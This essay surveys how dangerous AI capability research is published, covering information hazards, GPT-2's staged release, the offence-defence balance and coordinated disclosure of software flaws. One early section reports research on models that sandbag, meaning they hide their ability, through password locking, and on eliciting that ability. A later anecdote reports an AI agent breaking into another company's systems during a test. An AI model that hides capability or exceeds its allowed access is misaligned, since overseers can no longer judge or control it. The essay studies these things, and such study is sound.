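# Openness and institutional support for research on dangerous AI capabilities

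## What dangerous-capability research is and what its authors can release

Dangerous-capability research measures, demonstrates, explains or uncovers things an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of the system. Typical subjects are helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computers, and breaking encryption. Defenders need the findings to prepare, but attackers can often use them too, so anyone who obtains a result has to decide what to do with it. The term covers four different activities.

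Capability evaluation is the most straightforward kind of dangerous-capability research. Researchers give a model questions or tasks and compare its score with those of other models or human experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a pre-release assessment of one language model, covered biological and chemical knowledge and experimental design. Some of its test sets are publicly available, while others stay private because they test skills relevant to harmful agents. The model scored at or below the level of comparable open models. Readers can use that result to judge how much to worry without learning any biology from it.

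A low score, though, may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the attempt to draw out a model's full ability, by better prompts, by further training (fine-tuning) or by intervening on the model's internal activity. It matters because developers increasingly justify releasing a model with tests showing that it cannot do something dangerous, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes. The paper's experiments tested two harmless abilities, answering multiple-choice questions and writing code. In eleven models that gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, steering the internal activity recovered as much ability as fine-tuning did. Steering also drew out hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code.

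All these models belong to another branch of the field, which builds "model organisms". These are models, usually small, that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a common technique called password locking. Researchers train a model to answer correctly when the prompt contains a certain string and badly when it doesn't. Because they know the model has the ability, they can check whether an elicitation method finds it.

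The remaining activity concerns the world more than the model, because an AI system may discover a weakness in something people already rely on. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic could safely publish that count, but not a list of the flaws before anyone had repaired them. Restricting access to the model does not remove such flaws, and somebody else may find them.

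### Information hazards and dual-use research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it, is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Lies and errors fall outside the definition. Bostrom's long catalogue includes three forms that matter here:

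- A **data hazard** lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An **idea hazard** needs no details, because a well-prepared reader can work them out. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible is enough to encourage imitators; Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb.
- An **attention hazard** can come from facts that are already public. An adversary faces a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and a publication that singles out the potent ones shortens the search. Clumsy suppression can have the same effect, because secrets attract interest.

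Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, adapted this scheme to machine learning and asked whom each hazard helps. They added the product hazard, meaning software that can be used for harm without modification, which mostly helps people with little skill or a weak motive. Data hazards help people who have some technical ability but lack good researchers. Attention hazards help people who had not realised a technology could serve them. The remedies can conflict. For example, keeping quiet about voice-cloning fraud reduces the attention hazard, but telephone companies may need some public alarm before they make it harder to fake a caller's number.

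Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Some dual-use research is also an information hazard, but not all information hazards are dual-use. Bostrom, for example, counts film spoilers as an information hazard. In AI, the dual-use label covers so much research that it is not very informative. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of research on software that can hold a convincing conversation, which can be used to comfort people or to manipulate them at scale.

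Neither concept is in itself an argument for secrecy. Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing, and warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. It is more useful to ask which part of a result is hazardous, and to whom.

### The parts of a result

A research group that finishes a project can release some of its outputs and withhold others. The list below extends one for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020).

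- **The fact that a result exists.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this option for outside reviews of AI companies: the evaluators disclose the developer, the purpose and the dates, and publish no findings. The public then cannot judge whether the developer dealt with any problems.
- **The headline finding**, for instance that a model scored below human experts on a test.
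- **The method**, in more or less detail.
- **The data**, which may be training text, test questions or records of what a model produced.
- **The code**, where code for training a model is separable from code for running one.
- **The model weights**, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run and alter the model out of the developer's sight.
- **Easy-to-use tools**, such as a website that lets people with no technical skill use the model.

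Which part of the work is most dangerous to release depends on the research. The weights and tools matter most for a model that writes spam, while a paragraph describing the method may account for all the danger from an unrepaired browser flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that leaving out code and tools makes a publication harder for less capable attackers to apply, but also for less capable defenders, and that others often build the missing tools later.

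A group also chooses who receives each part and when. The possible recipients Ovadya and Whittlestone list range from the general public, to anyone who asks and is approved, to people whom an auditor has cleared for a given level of hazard (a form of tiered access). The group can publish immediately, on a fixed date, after a periodic review, after an outside event such as another team's replication, or in stages of increasing power. Researchers already make such choices. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) note in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that most laboratories do not always publish everything needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

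The word "open" obscures much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that most models people call open source are really open-weight, meaning the developer provides the weights but keeps the training code and data. Releasing a model also doesn't guarantee that people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors, even at reduced precision. A closed model with a simple chat page can reach far more people, including malicious ones with few computer skills.

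One asymmetry runs through all these choices. A group can publish later what it withholds now, but it cannot recall what it has published.

### GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that the company OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, led AI researchers to argue about these questions in public. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented sample outputs and test scores. OpenAI also released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size), because it feared the model would be used for misleading news articles,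 impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would and to gain time for discussion.

Staged release, which means releasing in steps and watching for harm between them, was a later idea. MIT Technology Review described it as a May 2019 revision of OpenAI's original stance. The full sequence of releases took nine months.

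| 2019 | Largest public version | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Model legal agreement for sharing models, first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Detector for GPT-2 text, updated report |

Four research institutions studied the larger models in the meantime, and not all the evidence favoured release. People surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. But the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's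 output, and the company had estimated in August that a deployed detection system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but its monitoring was limited. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) relied largely on monitoring public forums and acknowledged that states and other skilled groups are hard to observe. Even if no misuse occurred, the delay may have worked or the danger may have been slight all along. The team did see some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May. It attributed this talk to media attention after the February announcement, which would make the warning itself a small attention hazard.

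By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs before OpenAI released the full model. According to *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, they had no experience in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the test texts. They argued that many others could do the same and that defenders needed large models to counter machine-written text.

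The replication is good evidence that withholding weights delays others by only months once the method is public, but weaker evidence that withholding was pointless. The students adapted code from Grover, a similar model by another group, and followed OpenAI's published account of how it had collected its data. Until they put their own weights online, somebody with neither their skills nor $50,000 for computing still faced a real barrier. Their substitute for the withheld training data remained in use after the dispute ended. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023 alone, and Gokaslan attributed the dataset's standing to OpenAI never having released the original.

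Critics attacked the decision mostly for its secrecy. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, records accusations of fear-mongering for publicity and a suggestion that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the withholding either futile or a disingenuous bid for press coverage. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a more tentative case for release. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* took the opposite side, arguing that developers must consider how people will misuse the models they release. On that view, OpenAI needed to justify its later release of the full model. Much of the disagreement was about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, and in 2019 neither side had much evidence about that.

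### Practice since 2019

Several groups followed OpenAI's example within months, including Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and the makers of Grover. But staged release proved fragile. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Falling costs also made withholding a model less effective. By 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20, according to Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. Jack Clark, who had helped make the 2019 decision at OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that one can be right about a future risk and still be unlikely to get its timing right, as Willison (2024) relays in *GPT-2 five years later*.

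The clearest successor to the GPT-2 decision is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a detailed report on the model's capabilities and safety tests but chose not to make the model generally available. In June 2026 it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic could point to thousands of actual vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI had acted on a forecast. A company that hosts its model and keeps the weights can also cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous, which OpenAI could not do once people had downloaded GPT-2.

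Written policy has changed less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to publish evaluation results while minimising information hazards, and argues that the company should explain its criteria for removing information in more detail, to leave less to its discretion.

That objection is as much about who decides as about what is published, and these are separate decisions. What to publish can be decided separately for each part of the work and each recipient. Crootof's candidates for who decides include the researchers themselves, their institution, an independent board and a government body. A third decision, what to fund, comes before there are any results to argue over. The choice of research directions affects which hazards come to light and whether anyone is working on the defences.

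## Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

Published research reaches both attackers and defenders, so its effect on misuse depends on which group can do more with it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the offence-defence balance of scientific knowledge. Their 2020 framework breaks the balance into factors that researchers can estimate before they publish. They wrote it partly to correct AI researchers' tendency to assume that publishing helps defenders more. AI researchers had borrowed their arguments about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often does favour defenders.

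### The five factors

Counterfactual possession is the chance that someone would obtain the knowledge even if nobody published it. Attackers might discover it themselves, steal it or learn it from one another, and the more likely this is, the less danger publication adds. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people manipulate what AI search engines cite, was published partly on these grounds. Firms already sell such manipulation, so the researchers judged that defenders would learn more from their measurements than manipulators would, though they withheld their templates for generating content. Counterfactual possession also applies to defenders, who gain little from an article about a weakness they already know.

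Attackers of middling ability gain most from publication, because they are good enough to carry out a published attack but not to invent one. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". A well-funded intelligence agency may gain little, because it would probably have made the discovery anyway, and so does somebody who cannot follow the paper. Working code extends the zone to less skilled people.

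The other three factors determine what defenders can do once they know:

- **Resources for finding solutions.** Publication may bring many more people to work on a defence, or hardly any.
- **Whether a solution exists.** Some weaknesses lie in things nobody can redesign, such as the human body or people's readiness to trust a familiar voice.
- **The cost of spreading it.** A fix protects only the people who adopt it.

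Researchers often assume that publishing helps defenders. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito audited 54 papers that presented AI agents for breaking into computer systems. About 57% recognised that the work was dual-use, but only 15% reported a concrete step to reduce misuse. Half released their code or printed the prompts that drive the attack. Fewer than a third advised defenders on how to protect themselves, and most of that advice was short and generic.

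### Software bugs, pathogens and master keys

All five factors usually favor publishing software flaws. Other people, including criminals, often find the same flaw independently. Many engineers can work on it, and the vendor can normally write a fix, then distribute it over the internet at almost no cost.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a publication that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. Few attackers would have worked out how to make it alone, so publication helps them a lot. Defenders may need years to develop a vaccine and might fail. If they succeed, they would still have to get it to most of the population.

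Their third example is the master key. In many offices, schools, apartment complexes and dormitories, each occupant's key opens one door and a master key opens them all. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, warned that in most such systems anyone with one occupant's key could make the master key, with little skill and without leaving evidence.

In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze recalls that most of the angry letters from locksmiths complained both that everyone already knew about the weakness and that it was far too dangerous to publish. Blaze had heard that the trade had known for over half a century without warning its customers. Lock designs that resisted the attack had existed for years, but they sold badly because buyers saw no reason to prefer them. In *Locks and Full Disclosure* (2003), the security writer Bruce Schneier points out that criminals knew too, citing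 a thief who in 1994 made a master key to a series of safe-deposit boxes and stole $1.5 million in jewels. Schneier argues that many customers would have given up master keys had they known about the weakness, even if there had been no better locks on the market.

The locksmiths had a better argument than their letters suggest. Sassaman (2003), in a mailing-list post titled *Master Key Copying Revealed*, explained that the physical security trade generally doubts whether users are the best judges of the threats they face. The locksmiths' case was also stronger because fixing the flaw Blaze described meant replacing the locks in each building by hand. Until that was done, publication mostly helped burglars who had not already heard the folklore. New buildings could benefit at once. Publication could therefore make existing buildings less safe for years and still be the right choice over several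 decades.

### A worked example

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Let 100 be the loss if attackers have the knowledge and nobody is protected. Let *q* be the chance that attackers get the knowledge even if the finder stays silent, and let *d* be the share of the loss that publication lets defenders prevent.

Silence then leads to an average harm of 100*q*. With publication, attackers certainly gain the knowledge, but defenders can use it too, so the average harm is 100(1 − *d*). Publication is therefore better only if *q* + *d* is greater than 1.

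The last three factors all affect *d*. For a software bug, suppose somebody has a 95% chance of finding a fix, and 80% of exposed machines install it in time. Then *d* is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. For a pathogen, suppose there is a 30% chance of a timely vaccine, and it reaches half the population. Then *d* is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.

The finder could also tell defenders privately, with a 10% risk that the secret leaks. The chance that attackers get the knowledge, either on their own or through the leak, is then *q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which is 0.64 for the bug and 0.19 for the pathogen. Multiplying this chance by 100(1 − *d*) gives the expected harm.

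| Invented case | *q* | *d* | Silence | Publication | Private sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | 0.6 | 0.76 | 60 | 24 | about 15 |
| Pathogen | 0.1 | 0.15 | 10 | 85 | about 16 |

Private sharing is the best choice for the bug. For the pathogen, it is worse than silence because defenders can do so little that even a small risk of a leak outweighs the benefit. Sharing the pathogen result privately would be better than silence only if the leak risk were below about 2%. The result for the bug depends on the generous assumption that a private group of defenders can prevent as much harm as the whole world could. If sharing only with insiders reduced *d* below about 0.63, publication would be the better choice.

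The model leaves out a lot, most obviously time. Suppose *q* is 0.6 for the master key and *d* is only 0.3 in the first few years. Publication then leads to a loss of 70, compared with 60 for silence. If builders gradually install better locks and *d* rises to 0.5, the loss from publication falls to 50, which makes it the better choice.

Two other simplifications bias the model toward publication. It treats attackers as a single group, although information that only a few experts have will usually do less damage than information that thousands of people can read. It also assumes that defenders learn nothing without publication, when they might find the problem themselves. Counting only harm biases the model the other way, because it ignores the scientific and economic benefits of publication. The model also averages over outcomes, which is a poor guide when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

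### Grover

Much AI research doesn't fit the software pattern well. When an AI system exploits people's trust, there may be no equivalent of a patch. Grover, a 2019 language model built to write fake news, is a useful test of the comparison because its makers defended its release in computer security terms.

In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers, who led the project at the University of Washington, gave three reasons for releasing the model. Existing models wrote too poorly and were too hard to control to do serious damage. The largest version of Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so a determined adversary could build a bigger one. Researchers also needed strong generators to study attacks and build defences. Grover was the leading detector of machine-written news. It distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92–97% accuracy and caught 96% of GPT-2's without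 being trained on any.

Even with those figures, most of the articles a detector flags can be human-written. Suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written and that a detector judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong. This is why OpenAI thought a working detection system would need accuracy of at least 99.9%. Deploying a detector widely looked easier, since a few large platforms could have run one for everyone.

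The team released the model more cautiously than its argument for release would suggest. It published the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest one to over 30 research teams that applied. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews, Shevlane reports that Zellers vetted applicants largely by searching for their names online. Shevlane also asks whether an attacker could have recovered the generator from the public detector, which was adapted from it. If so, publishing the defence also made the attack available. Zellers, too, called the process far from ideal, objected that the team had made up its own rules, and asked for community norms against releasing attacks without defences.

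### "Someone else will publish it soon"

Zellers's point about replication is a version of the most common defence of publication, that withholding a result is useless because another group will publish it within months. The same argument came up in 2019, when AI researchers played the part of a company's review panel. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the exercise in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* One lesson they drew was that withholding research may delay similar work by only a few months or years.

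Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the possibility that other researchers will publish the same result from counterfactual possession. They do so because they are asking what a research community should make public, and those researchers' decisions are part of that question. If two laboratories hold the same hazardous result, each can cite the other as its reason to publish, and the result comes out even though both would have preferred to keep it quiet. Something like this happened in September 2019, when the Grover team released its largest model and gave as a reason that others had already released similar ones.

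One reply is that this argument ignores real circumstances, because a single researcher does not set policy for the field, and the field is hard to coordinate. Shevlane notes that one leading AI conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and that universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing. Whatever an ideal community would do, a researcher whose rival will publish the same finding next month can delay its release by only a month.

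But rivals' plans can change. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of future AI, persuaded Connor Leahy, the student who built a copy of GPT-2, not to release it. The researcher conceded that releasing this model would do little direct harm, but argued that respecting another group's caution would set a precedent for more dangerous systems. OpenAI's warnings about misuse had not convinced Leahy. Others went ahead anyway, and Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months.

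The argument that another group will publish similar work anyway is only as strong as the evidence for it. A researcher who can name the group, its likely publication date and the level of detail it will publish has a real reason to go ahead. A general belief that progress is inevitable is a much weaker reason, because it would justify publishing anything. Even if another group is certain to publish, defenders may still be able to use the time before it does. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest treating the decision as a choice about delay, and asking how much lead time a defence needs and whether a few central organisations could put it in place.

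### What openness offers besides security

Publication has some benefits that counting attacks does not measure. Other scientists can check a result only if they can see how it was obtained, and with AI models the surest check is to run the model. Such checks matter for dangerous-capability research because a company that reports a reassuring test score benefits from that result. Open publication also lets more people take part, since researchers can submit to the main AI conferences from anywhere in the world without a university post.

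Schneier's argument about locks centred on accountability. Customers who know about a weakness can press vendors to fix it, and citizens can judge whether a government's security measures work. When weaknesses are kept secret, both groups have to rely on people who may prefer to do nothing.

Withholding also concentrates knowledge among those who already have it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, worry that American and Chinese companies control most of the powerful models and could restrict access unfairly. Their best example is an accident in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the agent's hacking ability. When Hugging Face investigated, its preferred model, made by Anthropic, refused to help because the model's safeguards treated the work as hacking, so Hugging Face had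 to switch to an open-weight model.

Openness doesn't require researchers to publish everything. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes separating openness about evidence from openness about capabilities, so that outsiders can examine the support for a claim without receiving the prompts, weights or attack details that make it dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats some capability testing as research in which rival developers and countries share an interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. This separation is limited when the claim is that a certain method brings out a hidden ability, because nobody can fully replicate the result without the method.

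### The case for restraint

The strongest argument for withholding research is that publication can't be undone. This is a greater problem for ideas than for models, since a developer can keep a model on its own servers. Leahy told Shevlane that almost all the damage from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, came from the paper and not the model, because the paper showed competitors that making models bigger would keep improving them. That is one researcher's opinion, but if it is even partly right, a laboratory that guards its weights carefully can still reveal its most important information by publishing a paper.

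Irreversibility matters more as the possible harm grows. If someone wrongly withholds a software bug, some computers stay exposed for longer, but the finder can correct the mistake by publishing. Wrongly publishing a way to make a pathogen could kill very large numbers of people, and no later decision would undo it. The worked example hides this difference because the number 100 stands for a much larger loss in the second case. *Link and commentary* (2020), a forum post on Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, says the paper never explicitly discusses global catastrophes. Its factors still apply to such cases, but someone who fears an irrecoverable outcome may reasonably want *q* + *d* to be well above 1 before publishing.

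Slow defences strengthen the case for restraint, because attackers can act during the whole period between publication and protection. The main weakness of that case is that people may keep a flaw secret without using the time to protect anyone, as the locksmiths did for half a century. Restraint is much easier to defend if somebody is working on the remedy in the meantime, and if someone outside the group keeping the secret will check on progress by a set date.

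### What has changed since 2020

When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, turning a published finding into an attack took human skill and time. That is much less true for software now. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how, on 31 August 2026, an operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents wrote attacks for two bugs that had been public for four days, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The campaign used a cheap open-weight model and eventually hit 395 organisations in 48 countries. Somebody who can direct hundreds of agents is hardly a novice, so the case is better evidence about speed than about unskilled attackers. But Happe, Cito and Wachter find that the skill needed for such attacks has dropped sharply.

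The Goldilocks zone therefore now includes less capable attackers. Leaving code out of a paper used to hold them back, but it protects less when an AI agent can write the code. Security fixes can also reveal the flaws they repair. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports on a system that analyses fixes to attack machines that have not installed them.

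Counterfactual possession, the likelihood that attackers would get the knowledge without publication, has also risen. In March 2026 the security researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted, in a post that Willison quotes, that much high-impact vulnerability research would soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking for flaws. By August, agents could find an exploit from hints alone. *Just a rumour of a bug* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a security fix for discussion and saw suspicious probes arrive within about ten minutes. According to *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), Madhavapeddy's own agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of it.

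This weakens the case for silence about software flaws and makes private sharing riskier too. But it does not automatically favour immediate publication, because a head start for defenders keeps some value even if the flaw is quite likely to leak. In the worked example, raising the leak risk for the bug from 10% to 50% increases the expected harm from private sharing only from about 15 to 19, still below the 24 for publication.

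The change is also uneven. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that language models do best on software resembling their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They are probably weaker on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. Attackers are less likely to find flaws there unaided, and owners often cannot update the systems quickly. Publishing a flaw in a hospital device may therefore be more like publishing the master-key attack than publishing a browser bug.

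Defenders have gained too, mostly in finding flaws. Happe, Cito and Wachter cite 423 security fixes in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Results have been more mixed for cURL, a widely used networking tool. AI-written bug reports flooded the project in 2025, and the share that proved valid fell from about 15% to 5%. The reports later improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. More resources for finding problems have left the maintainers short of people to deal with the results.

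There is little evidence on whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 contests between AI attackers and defenders, in which defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities and attackers got an initial foothold in 28.3%. When defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but there were too few contests to conclude that the sides are equal. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model, suggests that speeding up one part of the defence may not help much. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and patching, but the discovery of flaws becomes the bottleneck and the number of exploits grows without limit. Happe, Cito and Wachter expect attackers to benefit more in the short term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance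 as uncertain, but notes that defenders in critical sectors are at a disadvantage because, unlike attackers, they need assurance that an AI tool is reliable.

The 2020 reasoning has held up better for pathogens. Happe, Cito and Wachter note that a biological laboratory is still expensive to set up, while an AI hacking agent costs little to run or copy. An AI system that explained a biology paper to unskilled readers would still let more people misuse its findings, and it would not speed up the delivery of a vaccine.

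Even in software, where defences spread most easily, the work that people have to do is still slow. On 19 August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. They reported it five days later. According to a timeline that Willison reproduces, PHP's maintainers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released a fix on 21 October. By then, word of the flaw had leaked and attackers were already trying to exploit it.

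## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws and its use for AI

Most of the software industry uses coordinated disclosure, the procedure followed in the two months between the report of the PHP flaw and its repair. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed deadline. Shevlane and Dafoe note that OpenAI described the staged release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for the same practice. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped to copy the model, used the comparison to criticize OpenAI, since software researchers often wait only about a month before going public.

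### One flaw from discovery to publication

wolfSSL is an open-source library of encryption code that other programs build in. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview constructed an attack on it that could forge certificates, the digital credentials by which a browser recognises a website. A criminal could have used it to host a fake bank site that looked perfectly legitimate, as Anthropic explained that May. The mistake was in wolfSSL's code and not in the mathematics of encryption, so a patch could remove it.

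Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) describes the usual route for such a finding. The model produces a candidate, meaning a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project. For a commercial product, the report would go to the vendor. Some candidates go to maintainers without this check, for instance when the maintainers ask to see everything.

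The maintainers then confirm the flaw and write a patch. Most serious flaws also get an identifier from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone knows which flaw is being discussed. The wolfSSL flaw is CVE-2026-5194. By late May wolfSSL's maintainers had patched it, but Anthropic was still holding back its full technical analysis. The delay gives users time to install the new version before attackers can read how the old one fails.

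While a flaw is secret, outsiders normally have to take the finder's word for what it has found. Anthropic tries to limit this by publishing a hash of each report, a string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes. The discovery date is harder to check because it comes from the company's own records.

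### Why finders set deadlines

Researchers who reported flaws privately in the 1980s and early 1990s often heard nothing back. Vendors had little reason to spend money on a problem their customers didn't know about. Some researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing all the details at once, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. That got vendors' attention, but attackers read the same lists. A deadline is a compromise, because the finder keeps the flaw private for a while and the vendor knows when it will be made public.

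Deadlines seem to speed up repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, studied nine years of its own data and found that vendors produced patches faster when they had a deadline. It cut its deadline from 180 days to 120, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Microsoft objected that faster is not always better.

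The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws, gives vendors to fix what it reports. Security Magazine reported that by 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7% of these flaws in time. That rate is impressive, but the vendors were dealing with a famous team that found a few flaws a year in each target.

Project Zero has changed its disclosure policy several times. In 2020 it published flaws 90 days after reporting them, even if a patch had come out earlier. Willis (2021) announced a "90+30" rule, under which Project Zero waited another 30 days if the vendor patched in time, so that users could update. In July 2025 the team began announcing that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. Willis (2025) wanted to speed up the whole supply chain, because a chipmaker's fix doesn't protect users until the phone maker passes it on. The public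 list gives the company, product and dates but no technical details. One entry is for a flaw in Apple's image software, reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

The latest revision, of 13 November 2026, is the most drastic. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that Project Zero now publishes a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whatever the vendor has done. The period is 90 days at first, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. The table applies each rule to two examples from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

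| Vendor's patch | 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Details on day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | Details on day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, 23 days before the patch | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

For a vendor that patches quickly, the first step delays publication of the flaw, unless the vendor asks for it to be published earlier. The 60-day and 30-day limits will be the hard ones for vendors. Silvanovich's reason for dropping the extra 30 days is that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Workload is also a factor, because the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. It still makes rare exceptions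 for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

Bug bounties support coordinated disclosure. A vendor pays people who report flaws under its rules, which gives them a reason not to sell the flaws or publish them at once. Bounties make the most sense when finding flaws is the hard part. cURL ended its bounty in January 2026 because the money was attracting worthless AI-written reports.

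Coordination centres, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, find the right contact, pass one report to many vendors that share faulty code, and step in when a vendor doesn't answer. Anthropic commits in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* to try an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply.

### Project Glasswing and the backlog of 2026

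On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of the public. Anthropic hoped they would repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. About 50 partners had access at first (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project identified more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first month and later took in about 150 more organisations. From August, other customers could have their code scanned by the successor model, Mythos 5, but they received only its findings (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026).

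The security firm VulnCheck counted 93,450 software flaws published as CVEs in 2026 by 9 November. Anthropic found only 442 of them, about 0.5%, and attackers had exploited two of those 442, according to the firm's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

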